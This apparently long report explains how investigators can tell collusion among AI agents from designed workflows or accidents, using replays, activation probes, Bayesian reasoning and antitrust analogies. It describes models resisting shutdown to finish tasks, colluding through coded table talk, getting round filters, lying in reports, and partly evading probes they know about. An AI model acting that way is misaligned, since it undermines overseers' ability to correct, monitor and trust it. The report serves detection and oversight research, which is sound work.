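A loyal agent may ignore an order to stop because it is trying to finish its task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had resisted being shut down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. The resistance disappeared once the prompt clearly put shutdown ahead of the task. If the insurer's agents keep posting after an order to stop, the investigator should repeat the test with an order that explicitly overrides their other instructions. If the agents obeyed, that would show that they accept authority when it is clear, but it would not show what they were aiming for before.

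The position of the instruction matters too. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, and how often they did so depended on how strongly and clearly they were told to allow shutdown. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. An investigator who tries only one wording in one place could mistake a designed workflow for collusion.

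The opposite mistake is also possible, because colluding agents may obey instructions. B and C may not have known that company rules protected the label, and could stop at once if plainly ordered to. Colluders with a fixed habit may also be unable to adapt, like the thermostat.

An agent can adapt on its own even when the harm is accidental. If C's job is to post every table and the partner site rejects one, C may try a mailing list without consulting anyone. It would be more suspicious if A renamed the table to get it past the filter, because A's job is only to gather files. Even that could be a misguided favour, like those that Choudhury and colleagues observed between coding agents.

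In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, the operators' framework might have given a blocked sub-agent a new task, which would have made the whole system seem to adapt. The investigator should check whether the agents devised a workaround themselves or followed a new instruction from outside.

If several agents work together to get around an order that they have read and could not have misunderstood, that is strong evidence against both an accident and a benign workflow. The investigator learns much less from the test if the agents stop.

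### Finding the agent at fault

Researchers who debug teams of agents also want to know which agent caused a failure. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, define the decisive step as the earliest one at which correcting a single action would have turned failure into success, and the responsible agent as the one that acted at that step.

Models that try to find this step by reading the transcript have often done badly. Shah puts the best accuracy on Who&When, a widely used set of failed runs, at about 14%. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised GPT-4o's accuracy on part of this set from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and giving it the rules the human annotators had followed. They also found that the answer marked correct was doubtful in 14 of the 29 cases they reviewed. In one, a lead agent told a browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist, and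 the browsing agent clicked something unrelated, so both were at fault. On the 15 clear cases, GPT-5 found the step 53% of the time.

High scores can be misleading too. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), Naagarajan and Streif advise comparing any such method with a simple guess based on a step's position. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports that always blaming the last step was correct 67 to 96% of the time on existing tests, but did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step a replay could confirm.

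Replay is a better check because the investigator can correct the suspected step and see whether the run succeeds. Ma and colleagues edit the lead agent's plan or its instructions to the others, then run the rest three times. Luan and colleagues correct one suspicious step. Canale and Soulis ask a model to replace one action of a single agent, then let that agent continue five times. As a placebo, they also restart the agent at the same point with its original action, and they subtract the success rate of these runs from that of the runs with the replaced action.

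| Study | Result of the correction |
|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 18 to 28% of failed attempts succeeded on research tasks, and 49% on maths problems |
| Luan and colleagues | 20% of failures repaired, compared with at most 7% from up to three complete reruns |
| Canale and Soulis | Success rose by 51 percentage points over the placebo with the best of 13 models |

These rates measure how often the repair succeeded, not how often the method blamed the right agent. As a placebo, Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps without correcting anything, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. So if an investigator corrects a step and the leak disappears in a quarter of replays, the correction itself might have had no effect.

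A failed correction can also be uninformative. Ma and colleagues classed 29 to 67% of their tests on research tasks as inconclusive, often because an agent couldn't carry out the corrected instruction. One agent, for example, had no way to jump to the bottom of a web page. If B fails to keep the label because its software has nowhere to store one, we can't infer anything about B's aims from the replay.

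Canale and Soulis stress that even a successful repair does not identify the guilty agent. The insurer could have prevented the accident by having A leave out customer files, B keep the label or C check with staff. Under Xia and colleagues' definition, A would be responsible because its repair comes earliest, although A was only collecting files for an audit, as its team had asked. Fault in this sense is the first point where someone could have prevented the harm, which does not show who wanted it.

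### When a replay misleads

Replays of an episode can match one another and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp made five copies of each of 24 saved states in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random. The copies of each state always behaved alike, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, so the copies all had the same series of random failures, but not the one in the original run. Saving that position removed every difference. Investigators should therefore compare replays with the original run as well as with one another. The final results of the runs never differed, so a check on outcomes alone would have missed the problem. The experiment used no language model, and the effect on a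 model's decisions remains unmeasured.

The model's own randomness is harder to control. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a method that saves the random draws a model used to choose its words and reuses them with a different prompt, so that chance affects both versions in the same way. This requires control over how the model generates text, which customers of a commercial service may lack. Those without it have to rely on many repetitions instead.

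Randomness can also make a step look like the cause of the leak when it wasn't. If the investigator lets A choose its action again, B and C will choose again too, and the leak may disappear because C happened to ask a member of staff this time. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which choosing again still makes a detectable difference. So far, Shah has tested this method only on artificial examples with simulated tools.

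Some states cannot be restored. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden information, irreversible operations and outside services that change over time among the obstacles. The company that supplies C's model may have replaced it since the leak, in which case the investigator would be testing the newer model. For web browsing tasks, *CausalFlow* (2026) works around the missing environment by having a language model predict what would have happened after a change. This is a weak substitute because the prediction is another opinion about the transcript, and an investigator shouldn't report it as a replay.

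Edits can create situations that would never occur. If the investigator deletes C's comment about the filter but keeps B's promise to drop the label "from now on", the thread no longer makes sense. An invented history can also make the agents behave in ways they otherwise would not have. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which replacing past rounds of a game with made-up cooperative ones raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%.

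An edit may also give the model new information. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Applied mechanically, their definition implies that GPT-4 had wanted to teach the user. More likely, naming the explosive in the added sentence made the model recognise what it was translating or give more weight to avoiding harm.

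Finally, an agent may notice that it is in a test because the dates are old, the inbox is empty, or the copy of the partner site responds unusually fast. If C behaves well because it suspects it is being watched, collusion will look like a designed workflow that stops on request. Unedited replays provide a first check for this. If C published the table on the real night but does so in only 5 of 200 unedited runs, either the leak was rare or the replay differs from the original in some important way, and the edited versions will be hard to interpret.

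An order to stop is more conspicuous than a note about disk space, so it needs its own control. The investigator can send C an equally formal message from the same manager, withdrawing approval for an unrelated report. If C stops publishing customer data after that message too, the order's content probably isn't why it stopped.

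## Reading the models' internal states

Replays and transcripts show what an agent does and writes, but an agent can change both if it detects signs of a test. An investigator who can run the model directly can also examine its activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes from text at each of its layers before producing the next word. In Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, each list has 5,120 numbers. Activations can contain information that never appears in the model's output.

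An activation probe is a simple classifier that reads these numbers. To build one, researchers collect activations from agents they know to be colluding and from agents they know to be honest, then find the weights that best separate the two. For a new agent, the probe multiplies each activation z by its weight d and adds up the results:

$$s = z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + z_3d_3 + \dots$$

A high score means that the agent's internal state resembles those of the known colluders.

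### Finding the group

A lie needs only one agent, but collusion needs at least two, and the investigator usually doesn't know which. Among n agents there are

$$2^n - n - 1$$

possible groups of two or more. The insurer's A, B and C could form 4 groups. Five agents could form 26, and ten could form 1,013.

Rose and colleagues run a probe on every agent and combine the scores in a framework called HELIOS. It uses likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. One method, the generalised likelihood-ratio test, calculates the ratio for every possible group and keeps the largest. Another averages the ratios over all the groups.

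Suppose the insurer runs five agents. An innocent agent's score varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a colluder's varies in the same way around 2. The likelihood ratio for an agent with score s is then $e^{2s-2}$:

| Agent | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.2 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 0.07 | 0.3 |

If the scores are independent, a group's ratio is the product of its members' ratios. The best-fitting group is A, B and C, with a ratio of about 99. Adding E would cut this to 30, and leaving out A would cut it to 45. The average ratio over all 26 groups is 9.7.

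The 99 overstates the evidence because the investigator chose the group after seeing the scores. The 9.7 fairly measures the evidence that some group colluded, if all 26 groups were equally likely beforehand. The 99 can still be used to trigger an alarm if the investigator knows how often innocent nights reach it, which is about 1% of the time under the assumptions above.

A simpler test, which Rose and colleagues call Peak Suspicion, looks only at the highest score. Here is how it compares with the best-fitting group on this night and on another:

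| Scores of A to E | Innocent nights with a top score this high | Innocent nights with a best group this strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4, 2.1, 1.8, −0.3, 0.4 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.1, 0.3, 3.1, −0.3, −0.2 | 0.5% | 6% |

An investigator who accepts false alarms on 5% of innocent nights would flag the first night only with the group test and the second only with the top score. The second pattern could arise if the probe detected just one member of a colluding pair. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case and doubt that one exists. The best test depends on how many agents collude and how much collusion changes each one's activations.

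To keep the mathematics simple, they also assume that the scores are independent, but they admit that this generally won't hold. Agents that share a model and a conversation may all score high on the same nights, which would make innocent groups look suspicious, so it is safer to set the alarm threshold from scores on real innocent nights than from a formula.

### How well the probes do on NARCBench

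Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench to test their methods. They trained the probes on committee discussions in which four agents vote on a choice, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. In half of the runs, two members had a private channel for planning and secret instructions to push the worse option. The researchers discarded the runs in which these members didn't collude, which left 36 collusive runs and 50 honest ones.

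The researchers then tested the probes, without retraining, on two other kinds of task. The first kind, the transfer tasks, have different structures and include reviewing code, recommending shares and writing a news story together. The second is blackjack, in which one player secretly tracks which cards have been played and signals to a partner through small talk, using a code the pair invented. In one game, complaining about the weather meant the partner should sit out the next hand, and enthusiasm about the table's luck meant the partner should bet $150.

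The results are in AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If one picks a collusive run and an honest run at random, AUROC is the probability that the detector gives the collusive one the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The researchers tried five ways of combining the agents' activations or scores:

| Model | Transfer tasks, best method | Card game, best method | Card game, worst method |
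|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The card game results are impressive, since a Claude model that read the table talk after seeing examples of committee collusion caught only 11 of the 20 collusive games. But an investigator has to choose a method before knowing which will work best. Measuring how similar the agents' activations are to one another worked best for GPT-OSS-20B in the card game but was no better than guessing on Qwen3-32B's transfer tasks.

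AUROC also doesn't show how well a detector performs when false alarms have to be rare. On Llama's transfer tasks, a method with an AUROC of 0.92 caught only 38% of collusive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That 38% figure is itself unreliable because, as Mohsin and Rahman point out, there were at most 36 honest runs, so a 1% rate allowed no false alarms.

Larger teams made the transfer tasks harder. With two colluders among eight Qwen3-32B agents instead of four, the best method's AUROC was about 0.64, though it stayed at 1.00 in the card game.

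### Collusion, or an instruction to collude?

The honest runs in NARCBench had no private channel, so the controls did not include benign private coordination. Unlike the honest agents, the colluders were told to collude, talked in private and went along with the plan. A probe could score well by detecting any of these differences. Rose and colleagues confirmed that a probe could not separate two random halves of the honest agents. But neither half had been told to collude, so this check could not show whether the probes were responding to that instruction.

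Mohsin and Rahman tested whether a probe built with the NARCBench method could tell colluders from two kinds of agents that resemble them. Some agents coordinated privately for an honest reason. Others received the same instruction as the colluders, plus a note that they had decided to refuse, and did refuse. The probe separated colluders from the refusers no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.46, and from the honest coordinators with an AUROC of only 0.60.

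Another detector had the same weakness. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, describe AcMAS, which averages the activations of normal agents and flags any agent that strays too far from that average. They designed it to find agents that an attacker has compromised. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt its detection step and applied it to their committees:

| Type of agent | Share flagged |
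|---|---|
| Colluded | 88% |
| Refused to collude | 85% |
| Coordinated privately for an honest reason | 76% |
| Had no special instructions | 19% |

Including the look-alikes in the probe's training data seemed to solve the problem. The improved probe detected 86% of collusion attempts before the vote, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and gave the look-alikes low scores. But when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and private messages from the text and recalculated the activations, the probe's AUROC for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It had relied mostly on the instruction and the note about refusing. The drop may be partly because the probe was not trained on text with the instructions removed. However, the probe also flagged 59% of runs in which agents had the instruction but made no private deal and did not all vote as instructed.

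To isolate the decision, the researchers gave agents the same instruction and let them choose whether to join in. A probe trained to separate those who joined from those who refused had an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios. Its AUROC was still 0.73 in the earlier test with the instructions removed, so the activations seem to contain some information about the decision. But when used as an alarm, the best version of the probe caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents that had agreed on something in private. An investigator trying to tell a designed workflow from collusion would therefore get false alarms in the cases that matter most.

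Probes may be more useful for finding goals that no prompt mentions. Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents to pursue the colluders' goal and then gave every agent the same honest instructions. The improved probe separated these agents from similar ones trained on honest replies (AUROC 0.995), but its usual alarm threshold also flagged 21% of the honest runs. The probe may have detected traces of the colluders' writing style instead of a goal.

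### Collusion that nobody asked for

No person told the insurer's agents to collude, so a probe that mainly detects such an instruction might find nothing. Rose and colleagues tested their probes on uninstructed collusion using a set-up designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang. Two agents review each other's work over ten rounds. A system fault cuts their messages short, so neither can check the other's work properly, but sometimes they approve it anyway.

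The researchers classed 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. Three of their five methods did no better than guessing, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. A Claude model found that the agents had put the coordination into words in only 2 of the 229 rounds.

The other 227 rounds did not necessarily contain secret collusion that only a probe could find. A round counted as collusive if even one agent colluded, although the researchers' definition requires a group. An agent that approves work it cannot check may just be a careless reviewer, and Rose and colleagues leave open whether the agents colluded deliberately. The Claude model also looked for coordination only in the agents' reasons for their verdicts and their later reflections.

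Agents sometimes collude openly even when no one has instructed them to collude. On conversations in which agents colluded openly, Mohsin and Rahman's word-count classifier did well, but their probe did no better than guessing.

Rose and colleagues also tried to reproduce part of the Hugging Face incident, with agents that could find a request for help on a shared message board and post a solution there. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted one. The AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but four cases are too few to support any conclusion. The researchers had also trained the probes on a different model with longer lists of activations, which they cut to fit, although the numbers in the two models' lists have no fixed correspondence.

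Training probes on uninstructed examples might help. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told under instruction with lies it told spontaneously because the situation gave it an incentive. Probes trained on the spontaneous lies detected instructed ones with an AUROC of 0.999, while probes trained on instructed lies detected spontaneous ones with an AUROC of 0.918. The study tested one model acting alone, so the result may not hold for collusion.

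Researchers would also need examples of spontaneous collusion that they could label with confidence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such examples even for deception by a single model. The disputed 229 rounds suggest that collusion is no easier to label.

### Looking for a lie instead

An investigator could ask a narrower question, such as whether an agent knew that something it wrote was false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes to detect this on about 163,000 transcripts. To check an agent's actions, they add a question to the transcript, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then fill in the answer themselves, instead of having the agent respond, and compare the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No".

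In one test, two specially trained models each denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one denial was true. Nobody could have separated the true denials from the false ones using the denials alone, but a probe did so with an AUROC of 0.995, even without the models' written reasoning.

This could help with B's nightly report that all labels are intact. A high score would suggest that B knew the statement was false, while a low score would fit a badly written report template. But such a probe can only be as accurate as the model's beliefs. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained another model to steer business customers towards a particular cloud provider and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to customers on the free plan, with whom the model behaved normally. The researchers suggest that, when talking to those customers,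 the model may not believe it has the goal.

Agents can also collude without lying. C's comment that tables without a label go through was true, and Hollinsworth and colleagues do not try to detect true statements that mislead. A probe's performance depends on its training examples too. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes, attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompts, and recommends matching the probe to the kind of deception expected.

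### Agents that know about the probe

Das, Ponde and colleagues (2026) told colluding agents that a probe was monitoring them. According to Rose and colleagues, and to Mohsin and Rahman, the probe still ranked colluders above honest agents almost as well as before, but caught fewer colluders at a fixed threshold. This could happen if the warning lowered every agent's score by a similar amount, which would preserve the ranking but leave fewer colluders above the threshold.

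Mohsin and Rahman found the same pattern in their committees:

| What the agents knew | Collusion attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the monitor | 87% |
| A monitor was reading their messages and internal states | 71% |
| The same, and colluders had instructions to evade it | 55% |

False alarms almost disappeared, and lowering the threshold recovered much of the loss. An investigator should therefore set the threshold using honest agents that know as much about the monitoring as the suspects do. Neither study trained agents to evade the probe, and such training could be harder to counter than a warning in a prompt.

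### Who can use a probe

All these group methods need every agent's activations. A company that runs open models on its own computers can get them, as can a developer testing its own models. A company that rents a closed model usually can't, although the provider could run the probes for it. If A, B and C belonged to three companies using different providers, all three providers would have to cooperate. Each model would also need its own probe.

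Even if nobody saved the activations on the night of the leak, an investigator can recalculate them by feeding the same text through the model again. This requires the exact version of the model and everything each agent had read, so the complete timeline and the secured prompts are useful here too.

If the original model is no longer available, researchers can probe a different model as it reads the original's records. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents under pressure, tested this by feeding the records of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and probing GLM's activations. The AUROC for false statements was 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of deceptive records at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. Because the second model sees only the text, this method can detect deception that leaves traces there, but not what the Gemini agents knew and never wrote down.

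## Weighing the evidence and deciding

By now, the insurer's investigator may have a timeline, a fitness score, the comment thread, several hundred replays and perhaps some probe scores. Most of these fit more than one explanation. To combine them, the investigator has to estimate how probable each finding would be if people had designed the workflow, if the harm were an accident, and if the agents had colluded. Dividing one of these probabilities by another gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the finding favors one explanation over the other. A ratio of 1 means the finding favors neither, however suspicious it looks.

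| Evidence | What it separates | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A dated specification that covers the harmful step | Design from accident and collusion | Strong, if the workflow's owner could not have changed the date |
| A step missing from the declared workflow | Design from accident and collusion | Moderate, but weak where teams rarely update their documents |
| Actions that coincide more often than shared causes explain | None of the three, since agents can influence one another in all of them | Weak |
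| Harm that stops when the investigator removes a message | Accident from design and collusion | Weak to moderate |
| Messages that propose and accept a way round a safeguard | Accident from collusion, and design from collusion if nobody approved it | Strong for the plan, weaker for what caused the harm |
| A false report to staff | Collusion from design and accident | Moderate, since a faulty template could produce it |
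| Favouritism in near ties | Collusion from accident | Weak |
| One agent punishing another at its own expense | Collusion from accident | Moderate, if other changes don't provoke the same response |
| Several agents getting round a clear order | Collusion from design and accident | Strong |
| All the agents stopping when ordered to | Design from collusion | Weak, since colluders may obey |
| A high probe score | Collusion from accident | Weak to moderate |
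| A clean transcript | Design and accident from collusion | Weak, if the agents had a reason to hide anything |

Designed workflows and collusion are the hardest pair to tell apart. The best evidence is the record of what people approved and how the agents responded to an order they could not have misunderstood. A high probe score helps little because probes often fail to distinguish collusion from honest private coordination.

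### A worked calculation

Suppose that, before looking at the details, the investigator thinks there is a 90% chance that people designed the harmful sequence, a 9% chance that it was an accident and a 1% chance that the agents colluded. These starting probabilities are called priors. The investigator then makes three findings, with these invented probabilities:

| Finding | If designed | If accidental | If collusive |
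|---|---|---|---|
| The log contains a step absent from the declared workflow | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| The harmful step stops when the investigator removes a message | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| The agents find another route after the investigator blocks the first | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.6 |

Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of each explanation H after a finding E:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(H)\,P(E\mid H)}{\sum_{H'}P(H')\,P(E\mid H')}$$

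For the first finding, the investigator multiplies each prior by the probability in the table. This gives 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 for design, 0.09 × 0.6 = 0.054 for an accident and 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 for collusion. The total is 0.106, so the probability of collusion is 0.007 / 0.106, or about 7%. The results then become the priors for the next finding:

| Findings so far | Design | Accident | Collusion |
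|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Undeclared step | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Undeclared step, and removing a message stops the harm | 64% | 26% | 10% |
| All three | 15% | 15% | 70% |

The second finding makes a designed workflow more likely, though an investigator might have expected it to incriminate the agents. Designed workflows and collusion both depend on messages, so the finding is evidence only against an accident. Most of the probability that an accident loses goes to a designed workflow, which was already more likely than collusion.

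Collusion becomes the leading explanation when the agents find another route, because that is 30 times as probable under collusion as under design, and 12 times as probable under collusion as under an accident. Even after three findings that all fit collusion, there is still a 30% chance that the agents did not collude.

The investigator can measure some of these probabilities by counting how often undeclared steps occur on harmless nights, and by testing how often fresh copies of the agents get round a block when they have had no contact with one another. The probabilities under collusion are harder to measure because researchers usually have to tell agents to collude, and those agents may behave differently from agents that collude unprompted. If colluding agents found another route only 30% of the time, the final probability of collusion would be 54% instead of 70%.

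The calculation also omits the clerk, who had no authority but used the agents to carry out a plan. Suppose the investigator gives this explanation a prior of 1%, subtracted from the prior for design, and thinks it would produce all three findings as often as collusion would. The final probability of collusion then falls to 41%, and the probability that a person misused the agents is also 41%. None of the three findings distinguishes the two explanations, so the investigator has to check which account sent the requests.

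### When findings are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that, under each explanation, one finding doesn't make another more likely. If two monitoring systems report the same detour and the investigator counts it twice, the probability of collusion rises from 70% to 98%, although the investigator has learned nothing new.

Separate findings can also be related. An agent that adds an undeclared step may simply be prone to improvising, which would also make it more likely to work around a block. Suppose that, once an undeclared step has occurred, agents get around a block in 20% of designed workflows, 40% of accidents and 60% of collusion cases. The final probability of collusion is then only 21%.

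The investigator should therefore estimate how probable each finding is given the findings already counted. For the block, this means testing copies of agents that have already taken an undeclared step, rather than ordinary agents that follow their instructions closely.

Findings can also be stronger together than separately. C's comment that unlabelled tables get through the filter could be innocent, and a missing label could come from a file format. But if B had always kept labels and started dropping them a minute after opening C's comment, each finding makes the other harder to dismiss.

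### How much the starting point matters

Here is the result of the original calculation with different priors for collusion. The prior for design stays at 90%, and an accident gets the rest:

| Prior probability of collusion | After all three findings |
|---|---|
| 0.001% (10 in a million) | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 18% |
| 1% | 70% |
| 5% | 94% |

Two careful investigators could agree on every finding and still reach opposite conclusions because they started with different priors. They should therefore publish a table like this one instead of a single figure, so that readers can apply their own.

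A prior also has to be based on the right group of cases. The investigator is looking at a sequence that has already done harm, and collusion is probably more common among such sequences than among workflows in general. A company's records of past incidents are a useful guide, but they include only the collusion that somebody noticed.

Low priors cause the most trouble when a company monitors everything its agents do. Suppose it runs a million workflows, of which 10 are collusive. Its detector catches 90% of collusion and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the other workflows:

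| | Workflows | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Collusive | 10 | 9 |
| Not collusive | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0009%, which is far below any rate researchers have shown for collusion detectors. NARCBench has far too few honest runs to measure a rate that low.

A detector like this is still useful for deciding which workflows to investigate. Among the roughly 1,009 workflows with an alarm, the probability of collusion is about 0.9%, up from 0.001% before the alarm. If a second detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would flag about 8 of the 9 real cases and only 1 of the 1,000 false ones. But if both detectors misclassify honest private coordination as collusion, the second would repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

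The prior already accounts for the alarm that opened the case, so an investigator who starts from 0.9% because of that alarm can't count it again as a fourth finding.

### How American courts infer an agreement

Courts have faced a similar problem for decades. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A firm acting alone can usually charge what it likes, but executives who agree on prices with competitors can go to prison. Cartels rarely put their agreements in writing, so courts allow plaintiffs to prove an agreement with circumstantial evidence.

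Parallel conduct alone is not enough to show collusion. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of obstructing new competitors and agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that a complaint needs more than similar behaviour and a bare claim of conspiracy; it must include facts that make an agreement plausible. One reason was that the expense of searching its records can push a company to settle even an unfounded lawsuit.

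In an earlier case, *Matsushita* (1986), the court held that conduct equally consistent with lawful competition and conspiracy cannot by itself support a finding of conspiracy. Such conduct has a likelihood ratio of 1.

The additional evidence that courts look for is known as plus factors. Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues (2011), in *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law*, list the main ones:

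- actions against a firm's own interest unless others join in
- events that make sense only as the result of joint action
- regular opportunities to communicate
- results such as unusually high profits
- a missing or invented business reason for suspicious conduct

They complain that judges rarely explain why one factor counts for more than another, and propose to rank them by likelihood ratio. They call a factor's strength S, where F is the factor and C is collusion:

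$$S=\frac{P(F\mid C)}{P(F\mid \text{not }C)}$$

In their first example, firms stop rewarding sales staff for winning customers and start rewarding them for keeping prices high. If 15% of cartels do this but only 0.1% of competing firms do, the strength is 150, and a 25% prior for collusion rises to 98%. In the second example, firms' market shares stay the same from year to year. If this happens in two-thirds of cartels but also in a fifth of competitive markets, the strength is only 3.3, and the same prior rises to 53%.

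The second pattern is much more typical of cartels, but it is weaker evidence because it is also common among innocent firms. Investigators of AI agents can make the same mistake if they look for whatever colluding agents usually do. Almost all colluding agents divide up work and share information, but so do almost all other teams.

A factor's strength also depends on the industry. Machines that make linerboard, the outer layer of cardboard boxes, run day and night at a single speed, so the makers' shares of production hardly change even without a cartel. In the vitamin industry, where production varies more, stable shares are more suspicious.

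A high price is also better evidence of an agreement when it survives resistance from buyers. Two petrol stations in a small town might reach a high price just by watching each other's signs, but industrial buyers invite competing bids, bargain and threaten to go elsewhere. Kovacic and colleagues point out that Roche and BASF, the only two makers of one form of vitamin A in the 1990s, needed an explicit agreement to reach monopoly prices. Similarly, a leak that continues after someone has blocked it is better evidence than one nobody has tried to stop.

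Several moderate factors can together make a strong case. Starting from even odds, one factor with a strength of 10 raises the probability above 90%, and so do two independent factors with a strength of 4 each. Leslie (2021) argues in *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation* that federal courts increasingly make the mistake of examining each factor separately and dismissing it because it doesn't prove the case by itself. The Supreme Court told juries in 1962 to consider the evidence as a whole.

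### Shared pricing software

Courts have recently considered whether competitors are colluding when they all take advice from the same program. Two of the cases concern hotels that used Cendyn's software, which recommends room prices.

The first case was about Las Vegas hotels that adopted Cendyn's software one by one over about a decade, according to FindLaw's text of *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*. Guests complained that prices had risen as a result. They did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and during the appeal they dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the hotels. It reasoned that firms that independently buy the same advice still have every reason to compete.

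In July 2026, the Third Circuit reached the opposite result in the second case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.*, which concerned casino-hotels in Atlantic City. The plaintiffs alleged that the software combined the hotels' private, up-to-date prices and occupancy figures to produce its recommendations, that each hotel knew this, and that the hotels followed the recommendations 90% of the time.

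Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The software company is the hub, each hotel's contract with it is a spoke, and an agreement among the hotels is the rim. Without a rim, there are only separate contracts, as in Las Vegas. A lower court had found no rim in the Atlantic City complaint, but the Third Circuit disagreed and allowed the case to continue.

It gave particular weight to conduct against the hotels' own interest. A casino-hotel has a strong reason to fill its rooms, because guests gamble. In 2017, gambling brought in about 72% of the Atlantic City industry's revenue and rooms about 11%, according to state reports cited in the opinion. Yet the plaintiffs alleged that the hotels kept raising prices as they filled fewer rooms. Between 2017 and 2019, occupancy fell by 8% while room revenue rose by about 22%.

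The judges could think of no explanation except collusion, but those figures also fit a simpler one, that the software showed each hotel it had been charging too little for its rooms. Choosing between the two would require knowing how much gambling revenue the hotels lost because of the empty rooms, and whether a hotel would have made more money by cutting its prices while the others kept theirs. The court did not have to choose, because at such an early stage it had to accept the allegations as true.

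The two rulings therefore contradict each other less than their outcomes suggest. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* identifies the alleged pooling of confidential data as a significant difference between them.

Data was also central to the case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued the company in 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the software may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend rents, and any private data used to train it must be at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) records that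 the company accepted these terms without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing.

California's AB 325, a law in force since January 2026, prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and prohibits coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. The law also makes it easier to bring a case under the state's antitrust law, because a complaint only has to make an agreement plausible, without including facts that tend to rule out independent action.

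San Francisco went further and banned rent-setting algorithms. Under such a ban, nobody has to prove an agreement, but Hartline and colleagues object that it also excludes programs that would increase competition.

AI agents that share a model resemble the situation in Las Vegas, because they can act alike without any agreement. In simulations by Bichler and colleagues, prices stayed high only when all sellers used the same version of certain algorithms, and fell quickly when sellers used different ones. Shared memory that carries one agent's private information into another's decisions is closer to the Atlantic City allegations. But this comparison works best for agents from competing companies, since agents within one company usually have to share information.

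### Which plus factors apply to agents

Like the screens for bid rigging, plus factors depend on assumptions about what firms want. The Third Circuit sorts them into three kinds of evidence: a motive to conspire, actions against self-interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. An agent may have no self-interest to act against. It has an assigned task and sometimes a score, but the investigator can't assume it cares about either.

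| Plus factor | How well it applies to agents |
|---|---|
| Motive | Partly. A scoring rule that rewards the harmful result provides a possible motive, but not proof that the agents pursued it |
| Action against self-interest | Partly, if the investigator uses the agent's assigned task in place of its interests |
| Sharing private information | Well between companies, badly within one |
| Opportunity to communicate | Badly, since most teams of agents communicate constantly |
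| Unusually good results | Badly, since skilful teamwork produces them too |
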